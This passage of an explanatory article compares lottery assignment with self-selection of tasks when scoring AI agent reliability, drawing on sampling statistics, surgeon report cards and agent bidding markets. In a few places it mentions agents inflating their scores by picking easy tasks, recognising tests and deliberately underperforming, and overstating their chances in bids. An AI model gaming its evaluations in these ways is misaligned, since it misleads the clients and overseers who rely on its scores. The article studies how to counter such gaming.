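# Random assignment or self-selection of tasks in scoring the reliability of AI agents

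## What a reliability score measures and who picks the tasks

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or changing a booking. A reliability score summarises how often an agent does what its users asked. People and companies can use these scores to choose between agents and decide how much supervision each one needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes markets in which agents with poor records work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while those with good records work with minimal intervention.

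Every such score rests on a set of tasks, which either an evaluator draws at random or the agent chooses for itself. The difference matters because an agent may have information about its own competence that the evaluator lacks. It can use that information to raise its score without improving. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. But it can also use the information to take on work it will finish and leave the rest to others, which is what most clients would want.

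### The task pool and reliability

The task pool is the full set of tasks that a score is meant to cover, such as every refund request an airline will receive this year. Evaluators can seldom run an agent on the whole pool, so they use a sample, and how they choose it limits what they can conclude from the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models. Only 17.1% used random sampling from a defined task space, and 7.0% relied on it alone. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of readily available data. One of the paper's examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's setters chose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score on those questions would not predict performance on larger numbers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*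 (2026) lists the task sample and the mix of difficulty among the features of an evaluation that can change how agents rank.

Reliability here means the share of tasks in the pool that the agent would complete as required. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures these with twelve metrics designed to be independent of the plain success rate. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, explains that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns the nature of those failures. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of 15 agents, two agents have the same reliability score of 0.76, although one has an accuracy of 27.6% and the other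 46.7%. Reliability as defined here is close to what the Princeton group calls accuracy. This narrower definition makes the effect of task choice easiest to see, but measuring consistency or safety only on tasks the agent had chosen would raise the same difficulty.

Running each task once also doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. Four successes in five trials give 6/10 for k = 2. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single trial, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Newer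 models show a similar gap on some work. On one group of 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54.2% of the tasks and all three times on 31.2%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses "reliability" only for success on every run and calls the single-run success rate "capability".

### Coverage and the selective success rate

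When an agent may decline tasks, its record needs two numbers. Coverage is the share of the task pool that the agent attempts, and the selective success rate is the share of those attempts that succeed. Both ideas come from selective prediction, a branch of machine learning in which a model may abstain from answering. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with the risk-coverage curve, which plots a model's error against the share of cases it answers.

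The two numbers relate to reliability as follows:

reliability = coverage × selective success rate + (1 − coverage) × success rate on declined tasks

The evaluator can observe everything on the right except the last factor. An agent that declined 40% of the pool might have failed all of those tasks if it had tried them, or it might have been too cautious and could have completed most of them.

This gap can change how models rank. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports how several models did on 4,326 short factual questions that they could decline to answer. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and answered 38.2% of the full set correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% and answered 28.9% correctly. But Claude was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 38.0%, so Claude ranks higher if unanswered questions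 are left out. (The paper's other figures for GPT-4o imply 38.6%, which doesn't change the order.)

The selection of questions also affects this comparison, because the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Most of those answers came from GPT-4 models, so the filter may have made the set harder for GPT-4o than for a model from another company. Short factual questions are also much simpler than agent tasks, and both models date from 2024, so the result illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence of how often current agents would swap ranks.

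### Two agents and one hundred tasks

An invented example shows the effect without these complications. The pool holds 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Agent A is excellent on easy tasks and poor on hard ones, while agent B is fairly good on both.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing an easy task | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Chance of completing a hard task | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Expected completions, easy tasks | 57 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
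| Expected completions, hard tasks | 12 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Score on the whole pool | 69% | 76% |
| Score if the agent attempts only easy tasks | 95% | 80% |

Across the whole pool, B is ahead by seven points. If both agents attempt only the easy tasks, A is ahead by fifteen, even if neither agent misreports anything. Publishing coverage next to the score helps only a little. Both agents would show a coverage of 60%, so a client would know that 40 tasks are missing but not that B would have completed 28 of them and A only 12.

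The example counts single attempts. A stricter standard, which counts a task only if the agent completes it three times out of three, would change the order again. If the table's figures are the chances of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent, A would score about 53% on the whole pool and B about 44%, because B's 0.80 chance on an easy task falls to about 0.51 over three attempts, while A remains likely to succeed every time. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as completing a task before asking who should pick the tasks.

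### Four designs

Evaluators can divide the choice of tasks between themselves and the agent in several ways:

- Under lottery assignment, the evaluator draws tasks at random from the pool and the agent must attempt them. The chance that a given task comes up is its inclusion probability, which the evaluator sets. With enough draws at equal probability, A would score close to 69% and B close to 76%.
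- Under self-selection, the agent decides which tasks to attempt. Its record then consists of the work it chose, and the evaluator sees its coverage and its selective success rate.
- Under random enforcement, the agent first declares a list of commitments, each of them a checkable promise to complete a stated task to a stated standard. The evaluator then draws a random subset of the list, checks it and attaches consequences to the results.
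- Self-selection with forced draws leaves most of the choice to the agent, but a lottery assigns it some of the tasks it declined. If A declined all 40 hard tasks and the lottery gave it ten of them, it would complete about three. B would complete about seven.

Self-selection is the natural arrangement in a market. Tomašev and colleagues describe an auction queue in which agents bid for tasks as they arise. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates such a market, in which language-model agents decide which jobs to bid for and at what price. Each agent has a separate public reputation for every type of task, which the platform updates according to how well the agent performs. The platform also gives an agent a benchmark test when it spends a round on training instead of bidding, so some of the evidence comes from outside the jobs that agents win. *AgentReputation*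 (2026) likewise proposes reputation records that depend on the context of the work. In the example, separate records would help if the platform sorted tasks by difficulty, because a client could at least see that A had no record on hard tasks.

Random enforcement depends on promises that the agent cannot secretly change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends commitment devices such as smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) requires the owner of a secret benchmark under audit to commit cryptographically to the material before anyone knows the random selection. Otherwise the owner could see the selection and backdate a commitment to suit it. How much to check is a separate decision. In the model in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an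 audit takes place with probability q, and the auditor then checks a limited number of types of claim, picked uniformly at random.

A random check on commitments measures how often the agent keeps its promises, not how reliable it is over the whole pool. Agent A could promise only the 60 easy tasks. An honest audit would then find that it keeps about 95% of its promises, but would never sample the 40 hard tasks.

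In the model of delegation in *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user who does a task herself learns nothing about how the agent would have handled it. A forced draw provides that missing observation, which the evaluator can put into the equation above. For A this gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 69%, which is also what a lottery over the whole pool would approach.

### Measuring an agent and getting work done

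An evaluator needs to know how an agent performs across the task pool, including on tasks nobody would sensibly give it, while a client needs each task to go to an agent that will complete it. The four designs differ in how well they meet these two needs.

In the example, giving every task to B yields 76 completions. Giving the easy tasks to A and the hard ones to B is the best division and yields 57 + 28 = 85. Assigning each task by coin toss produces fair evidence about both agents, but yields 72.5 completions on average, which is 12.5 fewer per hundred tasks than the best division. Most of the loss comes from hard tasks that go to A, each of which reduces expected completions by 0.4.

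The best division of labour would also produce the most misleading scores. A's selective success rate would be 95% and B's 70%, so B would look 25 points weaker because it had taken the difficult tasks, even though it is the stronger agent over the whole pool.

Self-selection does not guarantee that division either. If each agent chooses tasks only to maximize its own selective success rate, both choose easy tasks, the 40 hard tasks go undone, and the agents complete at most 57 tasks. Self-selection gets more work done than a lottery only if something other than the success rate, such as a higher fee, makes hard tasks worth taking.

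Statisticians know a related conflict from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several options whose average payoffs are unknown. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compared two ways of judging a strategy. Cumulative regret is the total payoff lost during the trial by picking inferior options. Simple regret is the shortfall of the option that the decision-maker recommends at the end. They proved that a strategy with a lower guaranteed cumulative regret faces a higher floor on its simple regret. If ε(n) is the rate at which the strategy's cumulative regret can grow over n rounds, then for some ordering of the options the expected simple regret is at least

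(Δ/2) × e^(−D·ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant. The result holds for three or more success-or-failure options with distinct success rates below 100%. To reduce simple regret at the fastest rate, the decision-maker must try every option a number of times proportional to the length of the trial. To keep cumulative regret low, it should try inferior options only a logarithmic number of times.

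Their two examples apply well to agents. In a medical trial for a severe disease, the test patients themselves need a cure, so every poor treatment does harm. A cosmetics company tests its creams before selling any, so it loses little if a formula is bad. Running an agent on copies of old tasks resembles the cosmetics test, and assigning those tasks at random does little harm. Assigning live customer requests at random is closer to the medical trial.

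The theorem applies to long trials, though. For small and moderate numbers of rounds, Bubeck and colleagues found that strategies designed for low cumulative regret can also give the better final recommendation. The options in their model also have no private knowledge and cannot turn down a trial. The theory accounts for the resources that testing uses, but not for how an agent behaves when it gains from a high score.

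The choice between the designs therefore depends partly on whether agents can tell which tasks they will complete, and whether they choose and report honestly when a good score brings them more work. People also disagree about whether scores on self-chosen tasks are comparable at all, and about how to count a declined task or penalise a wrong answer. They dispute whether an agent under random enforcement can add trivially easy promises to make its harder ones less likely to be drawn, and how much an agent can still distort its score under a lottery, where it has no say in the tasks.

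## The case for drawing tasks by lottery

A lottery takes the choice of tasks away from the party that gains from a good score. An agent may be able to detect that it handles complicated refunds badly, and its developer may have trained it to avoid them, but neither affects a random draw. The evaluator can therefore trust the selection of tasks without first working out how well the agent can predict its own failures or how it responds to incentives. This works only if the evaluator records a result for every drawn task, because an agent that can skip some of them again influences which tasks count toward its score.

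### Why a random draw is unbiased

Suppose the pool holds N tasks, and y_i is 1 if the agent would complete task i and 0 otherwise. The agent's reliability is the average of y_i over the pool. The evaluator draws n tasks by lottery, so that each task has the same probability, n/N, of being included, and calculates the share that the agent completes. This sample mean is unbiased if its average over all the samples the lottery could produce equals the agent's reliability.

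When a lottery draws the tasks, the sample mean equals the agent's reliability on average. Task i adds y_i/n to the sample mean if it is drawn, which happens with probability n/N, so its average contribution is y_i/N. Adding these contributions over the whole pool gives the reliability. This holds whichever tasks the agent is good at. It also holds if the agent succeeds at a task only some of the time, in which case y_i is the agent's chance of success at task i.

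An evaluator may prefer unequal probabilities, for instance to see more of the hard tasks. The plain average would then be biased, but the evaluator can correct it by dividing each result by the inclusion probability π_i of its task. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952:

estimated reliability = (1/N) × Σ (y_i / π_i), summed over the drawn tasks

Agent A from the earlier example completes 95% of the 60 easy tasks and 30% of the 40 hard ones. If the evaluator draws 10 easy tasks, each with probability 1/6, and 20 hard tasks, each with probability 1/2, A completes on average 9.5 of the easy tasks and 6 of the hard ones. Its unweighted success rate is then 15.5/30, or 52%. If each easy success instead counts as six tasks and each hard success as two, the rate is (57 + 12)/100, or the correct 69%.

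The estimator requires the evaluator to know every task's inclusion probability, and none of these probabilities can be zero. Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable, because a single success on a task with a 1% chance of selection counts as a hundred successes.

### How many tasks a comparison takes

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single sample. Suppose the evaluator makes 100 independent draws from a large pool with the same mix of easy and hard tasks. The 95% margin of error for agent A is

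1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 100) = 0.09

or about 9 points either way. Agent B's reliability is 76%, so a hundred draws would often leave the order of the two agents unclear. Halving the margin takes four times as many draws.

The usual standard for a comparison is a two-sided test that wrongly reports a difference between equal agents 5% of the time and detects the real difference 80% of the time. The number of draws needed for each agent is

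n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.69 × 0.31 + 0.76 × 0.24) / 0.07²

which comes to roughly 630.

The evaluator can reduce this number by giving both agents the same tasks. An unusually hard draw then lowers both scores, so part of its effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. The size of the reduction depends on how often the agents fail at the same tasks. In the example, it is small if their results are independent among tasks of equal difficulty, because A and B have different strengths. It is much larger if their failures overlap as much as their success rates allow, among both the easy tasks and the hard ones, because their results would then differ on only 25% of the pool.

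| How the evaluator draws the tasks | Draws per agent |
|---|---|
| Separate random draws for A and B | 630 |
| Same tasks for both, results otherwise independent | 580 |
| Separate draws, each exactly 60% easy and 40% hard | 470 |
| Same tasks for both, failures overlapping as much as possible | 390 |

Stratified sampling, which fixes the proportions of easy and hard tasks, also reduces the margin for A at 100 draws from 9 points to under 7. It requires the evaluator to sort tasks by difficulty before the agent tries them.

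Running this many agent tasks can be expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 per task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. At that price, 630 draws would cost about $2,050 per agent.

### Auditing the work an agent chose

A marketplace might check a random tenth of an agent's completed jobs and publish the result as a random audit. The result is unbiased only for the jobs the agent took. If A took only easy tasks, auditing more of its jobs would narrow the margin of error around 95% without moving the estimate closer to 69%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator can't correct this either, because every task A declined has an inclusion probability of zero.

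Knowing what share of the pool an agent attempted puts only wide limits on its reliability over the whole pool. If A attempted 60% of the pool and completed 95% of those tasks, its reliability is between 57%, if it would have failed every task it declined, and 97%, if it would have completed them all. If B completed 80% of the same easy tasks, its range is 48% to 88%. Because the ranges overlap, no audit of the chosen tasks could show which agent is more reliable over the pool.

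Audit sampling is still useful for checking whether an agent reports its results truthfully, especially when each check is expensive. But it prevents cherry-picking only if the auditor draws tasks from the whole pool and the agent has to attempt every task drawn, and that procedure is lottery assignment.

### Surgery report cards

Public scoring of heart surgeons shows how much this distinction can matter. New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass patients by hospital in December 1990 and by surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for differences in patients' health, but they counted only patients who had the operation, so patients a surgeon turned down never appeared in that surgeon's figures.

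In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied the effects of the report cards using 1987 to 1994 claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. They followed about 970,000 patients who had bypass surgery and about 1.77 million who went to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, because most bypass operations are not emergencies. Hospitals have little choice over heart-attack patients, who usually stay at the hospital where they first arrive, so the report cards could hardly change who was in that group. The researchers compared changes in both groups in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. They measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the year before admission.

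After the report cards, the average severity of illness fell by about 4 to 5% among bypass patients relative to other states, but did not fall among heart-attack patients. Heart-attack patients became more likely to have bypass surgery within a year, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1%, but the whole increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before.

The policy appeared to help bypass patients, whose death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Among all heart-attack patients, the death rate did not fall and may have risen by about 0.45 points from a base of 33%, although the evidence for a rise was statistically weak. Sicker heart-attack patients did worse on other measures, including readmissions for heart failure, which rose by about 2.3 points from a base of 9.4%. Dranove and colleagues argue that the lower death rate among bypass patients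 reflected a shift towards healthier patients, not better care.

The paper gives several reasons why surgeons might select patients. Surgeons know more about a patient's condition than any adjustment formula includes. A few bad results can ruin a reputation, so a cautious surgeon may avoid risky patients even if the formula is right on average. Weaker surgeons also gain from taking healthy patients because their results on easy cases look nearly as good as those of the best surgeons. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

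The study covers only the first few years in two states. Only about a quarter of older bypass patients had had heart attacks, so heart attack patients are an imperfect stand-in for everyone who might need the operation. With only three nearby states as the comparison, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, though sicker patients still did worse. Some of the change was useful, as more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals.

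Researchers have since disputed how much of this the surgeons caused. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a Healthcare Economist blog post on research by Chen and Meinecke, notes that patients choose surgeons while surgeons choose patients, which makes the effects of the two choices hard to separate. Surgeons may also respond to a score by improving. In *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, Kolstad (2013) found that Pennsylvania surgeons responded to new information about their own performance even when it had no bearing on patient demand, and that this response was four times as large as their response to profit incentives.

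In England, however, the evidence is different. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) examined 111,431 bowel cancer patients in the National Health Service. According to the Royal College of Surgeons' *Response to The BMJ paper on public reporting of individual surgeons outcomes* (2018), the researchers found no evidence that surgeons avoided risky patients or manipulated data, and deaths after non-emergency operations fell substantially over the same period. But the study compared the years before and after public reporting began, and a summary by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine includes the researchers' warning that this can't establish cause and effect.

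*Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (2019) provides more recent evidence of caution, from US patients whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood. Patients in states with public reporting received mechanical heart support less often than those in other states, and were more likely to die in hospital. However, the states may differ in other ways, and the difference in deaths was not statistically significant among patients who had also had a heart attack.

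Reviews of public reporting are mixed too. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) describes the measured effects as mostly positive, with large differences between studies. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) found modest improvements in some outcomes and signs that surgeons avoid high-risk cases, but did not formally assess the quality of the studies it reviewed.

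Public scores on chosen work therefore do not always lead to selection. But who caused the shift in New York and Pennsylvania matters less for choosing a scoring method. Whether surgeons turned sick patients away or healthy patients came forward, the death rate among operated patients was a poor guide to how people with heart attacks fared. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who had a given operation. California and Wisconsin already did so, and the researchers found no robust evidence that those report cards changed who received surgery. This is weak support, because California's scheme took effect only in the last year of the data and both states relied on less detailed records.

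### Random subsets of agent benchmarks

Companies that compare AI agents often want to save money by running only part of a benchmark. They can draw the tasks at random or pick them using the results of earlier agents. The evaluator controls the selection either way, so comparing the two methods shows how precise a random draw is, but not whether it prevents cherry-picking.

Ndzomga compared chosen and random subsets of tasks on eight agent benchmarks. The chosen subsets contained tasks of medium difficulty, which 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved. A task that nearly every agent passes, or nearly every agent fails, does little to show which agent is better. Ndzomga drew random subsets of the same size 100 times. The table gives the rank correlation between the order of agents on the subset and their order on the full benchmark, where 1 means the same order.

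| Benchmark | Tasks used | Medium difficulty | Random, average | Random, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA | 77 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| USACO | 81 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| τ-bench Airline | 27 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
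| CoreBench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Excluding SciCode, which had only four tasks of medium difficulty, the averages are about 0.94 for the chosen subsets and 0.88 for the random ones. The gap is modest, but an operator who wants to save money makes only one draw, and a bad draw can change the agents' ranking substantially. This fits the arithmetic above, since with 20 independent draws agent A's margin of error would be about 20 points.

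A chosen subset of tasks can rank agents well and still give a poor estimate of how often each one succeeds. The average score on tasks of medium difficulty does not estimate the average over the pool, and Ndzomga advises operators to publish only rankings from it or to predict the full score from earlier agents' results. Those predictions became much less accurate for agents built on a scaffold (the software that manages a model's tools and memory) that was missing from the earlier data. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, R² (a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect predictions) fell from 0.90 to 0.65, while the corresponding rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92.

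Random draws compare better for estimating scores. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) estimated nine agents' full scores on a 295-task version of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer, from subsets of 32 tasks. For each agent, only the other eight agents' results could be used to choose the tasks. Uniform random draws missed the full score by 5.95 points on average, close to the 6.1 points that sampling theory gives for an agent that completes 70% of the tasks. Random draws balanced by difficulty missed by 5.08 points. The paper's own method, which looks for a subset with the same patterns of success and failure as the whole benchmark, missed by 4.42. Another method, which fitted a statistical model of each agent's ability, did worse than uniform random draws, missing by 8.08.

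At 50 tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues report a larger advantage for their method, with an error of 2.16 points against 4.02 for balanced random draws. But the method's error was 4.36 points at 49 tasks and 4.21 at 51, so part of the advantage at 50 was probably luck.

Balancing a random draw by difficulty gave more than half of the improvement at 32 tasks. It also keeps the inclusion probabilities known, so the evaluator can still use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The evaluator can also make a new draw each time, so developers don't know in advance which tasks to prepare for, as they would with a fixed, published subset.

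Neither study tests whether the benchmarks represent the work that clients need. Ndzomga calls benchmark tasks a convenience sample, and drawing at random from them gives an unbiased score only for the benchmark. An airline that wants to know how an agent would handle its refund requests has to draw tasks at random from those requests.

### The cost of assigning tasks at random

The main objection to a lottery is that it gives agents tasks they are likely to fail when another agent could have done them. In the example, A and B complete 12.5 fewer tasks per hundred under a lottery than under the best division of tasks between them.

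Supporters of lotteries can reply that only the tasks used for measurement need to be assigned at random. Suppose the airline receives 10,000 requests a year with the same mix of difficulty. Assigning all of them by coin toss would result in 1,250 fewer completions than the best division. If the airline assigns only 1,260 at random, about 630 to each agent, and divides the rest as well as possible, it loses about 158 completions, or less than 2% of the 8,500 it could have achieved. The random sample also helps the airline divide the work, because about 250 of A's 630 tasks would be hard, enough to estimate A's success rate on such tasks to within 6 percentage points.

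This reply works less well for small clients. A company with 1,000 requests a year would use up its workload before it could tell A from B with the same certainty. It could accept a less certain answer or share results with other companies, provided their tasks are similar. The reply also relies on weighting every failure equally, and some tasks are too dangerous to give to an agent just to find out whether it can do them.

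The airline could avoid that danger by running the agents on copies of past requests, but it would have to assume that they behave the same way on copies as on live requests. That may be false if an agent can recognise a test and deliberately underperforms. The airline would also need to test again when a developer releases a new version, because the old results came from a different agent.

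## The case for letting the agent choose

An evaluator who assigns tasks at random ignores information the agents have about their own strengths. If an agent can predict which refund requests it will handle well, an airline may get more of them resolved by letting it choose. This gain is the main argument for choice, and the argument is strongest where the agents have information the client cannot get from past scores.

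### Hunters and fishermen

The economist A. D. Roy described this kind of sorting in a 1951 paper on the distribution of earnings. In his example, people make a living by catching rabbits or by fishing for trout. They differ in both skills, and each person picks the occupation that pays them more. Someone fishes if

trout caught × price of a trout > rabbits caught × price of a rabbit

Suppose a trout sells for $4 and a rabbit for $1. Ann can catch 10 trout or 30 rabbits a week, so she earns $40 by fishing or $30 by hunting. Ben can catch 12 trout or 60 rabbits, so he earns $48 by fishing or $60 by hunting. If each chooses the work that pays more, Ann fishes, Ben hunts, and together they earn $100. If each tossed a coin to decide, they would earn $89 on average.

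Ben has an absolute advantage over Ann in both hunting rabbits and fishing for trout. But he gives up five rabbits for every trout he catches, while Ann gives up only three, so she has a comparative advantage in fishing. In the MIT lecture *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*, Autor (2026) explains that comparative advantage alone determines who does what, so the best fisherman may end up hunting. If the logarithms of the two skills follow a normal distribution, the people in at least one occupation will be better at it than average. This holds for both occupations only if the correlation between the skills is lower than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Under the same assumption about skills, *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) showed that free choice also makes earnings less unequal than random assignment would.

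Workers in Roy's model need only prices and knowledge of their own abilities to choose their work, so nobody has to measure them or assign them jobs. This is why the idea appeals to people who design markets for AI agents.

Unlike a hunter, an agent can work on many tasks at once, because a company can run many copies of it. If the copies cost nothing, each task should go to the agent with the best chance of completing it. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that auctions the steps of a reasoning problem to different language models, and recommends skipping the bidding when one model is best at everything, since the auction then has little to offer. Comparative advantage matters again when the stronger agent costs more or has limited capacity.

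### What choice adds in the example

In the earlier example, A completes 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while B completes 80% and 70%. If A takes the easy tasks and B the hard ones, they complete 85 of the 100 tasks, compared with an average of 72.5 when a coin toss assigns each task.

The agents can achieve this gain only if they know what they are good at. Suppose each task has probability q of reaching the agent that is better at it. The expected number of completions is

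60 + 25q

where 60 is the result of the worst division, with the easy tasks going to B and the hard ones to A. If the agents know their own success rates, q is 1 and they complete 85 tasks. If their choices are no better than guesses, q is 0.5 and they complete 72.5, so the gain disappears. The client could also give everything to B and get 76 completions. Letting the agents choose beats that only if more than 64% of the tasks reach the right agent.

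False beliefs can make self-selection worse than random assignment. Suppose every task goes to the agent that states the higher chance of success, and A wrongly believes that it completes 95% of hard tasks too. A would get every task and complete 69 of them. But if both agents overstated their chances by five percentage points, each task would still go to the agent more likely to complete it.

A client could also make the best division itself, using success rates from a lottery. Letting agents choose improves on this only if they can tell which tasks within each category they are likely to complete. Suppose both agents knew exactly which tasks they would complete, and their successes were independent within each category. Between them, they could then complete 99% of the easy tasks and 79% of the hard ones, or 91 of the 100. The six completions beyond the client's division come from knowledge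 about individual tasks, which average success rates don't contain.

### Bidding for tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, built a simple model of a market that uses this kind of knowledge. A client wants a task done and can hire a strong, expensive agent or a weaker, cheaper one. Each agent learns whether it can complete the task before it bids, and the client pays only for success. An agent that can do the task bids its cost, while one that can't has no reason to bid, so the client hires the cheapest capable agent. If p_L and p_H are the weak and strong agents' chances of being capable, and these are independent, the client gets the task done with probability

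p_L + (1 − p_L) × p_H

Running both agents and keeping whichever result works gives the same probability of success, but the client then pays for two attempts. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that the market does at least as well as either running both agents or always hiring the same one, provided the task is worth more than either agent costs. The proof assumes perfect self-knowledge, though they argue that a modest signal is enough in practice. Bidding adds little if the agents only repeat what the client already knows.

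Researchers used bidding to divide work between programs long before language models. In the contract net protocol, a well-known method according to *COALESCE* (2025), a manager announces a task, agents submit bids and the manager awards the contract. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a language model's bid as a self-assessment. Because models often overrate themselves, it recommends that bids also include the agent's success rate on similar tasks. *Agora* adjusts the agents' stated confidence before comparing their bids, and in *IEMAS* (2026) the platform itself predicts the agents' performance before running the auction. So these markets still need measurements of past performance, and assigning tasks at random is one way to get them.

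Fradkin and Krishnan also let six language models bid on 50 software repair tasks. Each bid included a price and the model's estimate of its chance of success, and the system chose the bid with the highest expected value. If the first attempt failed, a different model could try. They compared this with using GPT-5.2 for every task, and with a central router, GPT-5.2-pro, which read the tasks and assigned them to the same six models.

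| How the system chose a model | Tasks completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Bidding, first run | 29 |
| Bidding, second run | 23 |
| Bidding, with a summary of each model's past results | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 for every task | 24 |

The first bidding run did better than GPT-5.2 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, and using a variety of models on the second attempt may have helped more than the bidding. The two bidding runs used nominally the same conditions and still differed by six tasks, so none of the gaps in the table is strong evidence. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute most of the drop in the second run to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which bid aggressively, won many tasks and performed poorly on them. This is the same problem as A's false belief in the example. GPT-5.2 alone completed 37 of the same 50 tasks when it had better tools, so the models' tools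 also mattered more than the method of assignment.

Too little confidence wastes ability as well. In a separate simulation with 93 tasks, each model could win a task by asking for less than a randomly drawn limit between $0 and $1, and it lost $2 if it failed. To break even, a model with a chance p of success has to ask for

(computing cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

GPT-5.2 completed about 81% of the tasks, but its average estimate of its chance of success was 63%. A model that estimates a 63% chance has to bid at least $1.16, which is above every possible limit. With an estimate of 81%, it could bid about $0.48 plus computing costs. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of the auctions and earned less than one cent per task. With perfect self-knowledge, it would have earned about 39 cents per task. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may bid better.

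### Accepting and declining work

A simpler market offers an agent one contract at a time, which it can accept or decline. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models coding contracts in series of nine. A model gained $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure and earned nothing if it declined. The researchers chose contracts so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to complete each one. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which contracts it could complete would average $0.50 per contract offered.

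Over 512 of these series, GPT-4.1 hardly changed how often it accepted contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded to its earlier results by declining more work. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had some ability to tell which tasks it could complete from the start, and this did not improve. But a model that accepts nearly everything can't benefit from that ability.

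Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. The tasks were short, and the researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning to stop them from solving a task before they decided whether to accept it. Agents with time to inspect a longer job might choose differently.

Agents can also volunteer for work without payment. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions whose answers lay in large collections of files. Each helper agent had studied one group of files, and a main agent had to get the right information from the helpers. In one version, the main agent assigned requests to particular helpers. In the other, it posted requests on a shared board, and each helper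 decided whether to respond.

Volunteering did better with all four language models tested. Averaged over three benchmarks, the score rose from 24.0% to 28.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 27.6% to 31.4% with Claude 4 Opus. Salemi and colleagues credit the helpers' freedom to choose. The argument for choice requires helpers to have private knowledge, and these helpers had it, although it was about their files and not their own competence. But several helpers could answer the same request, and in one example three out of eight did. Volunteering also cost about 1.8 times as much per question, so some of the improvement may have come from having more help.

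### Workers who pick easy jobs first

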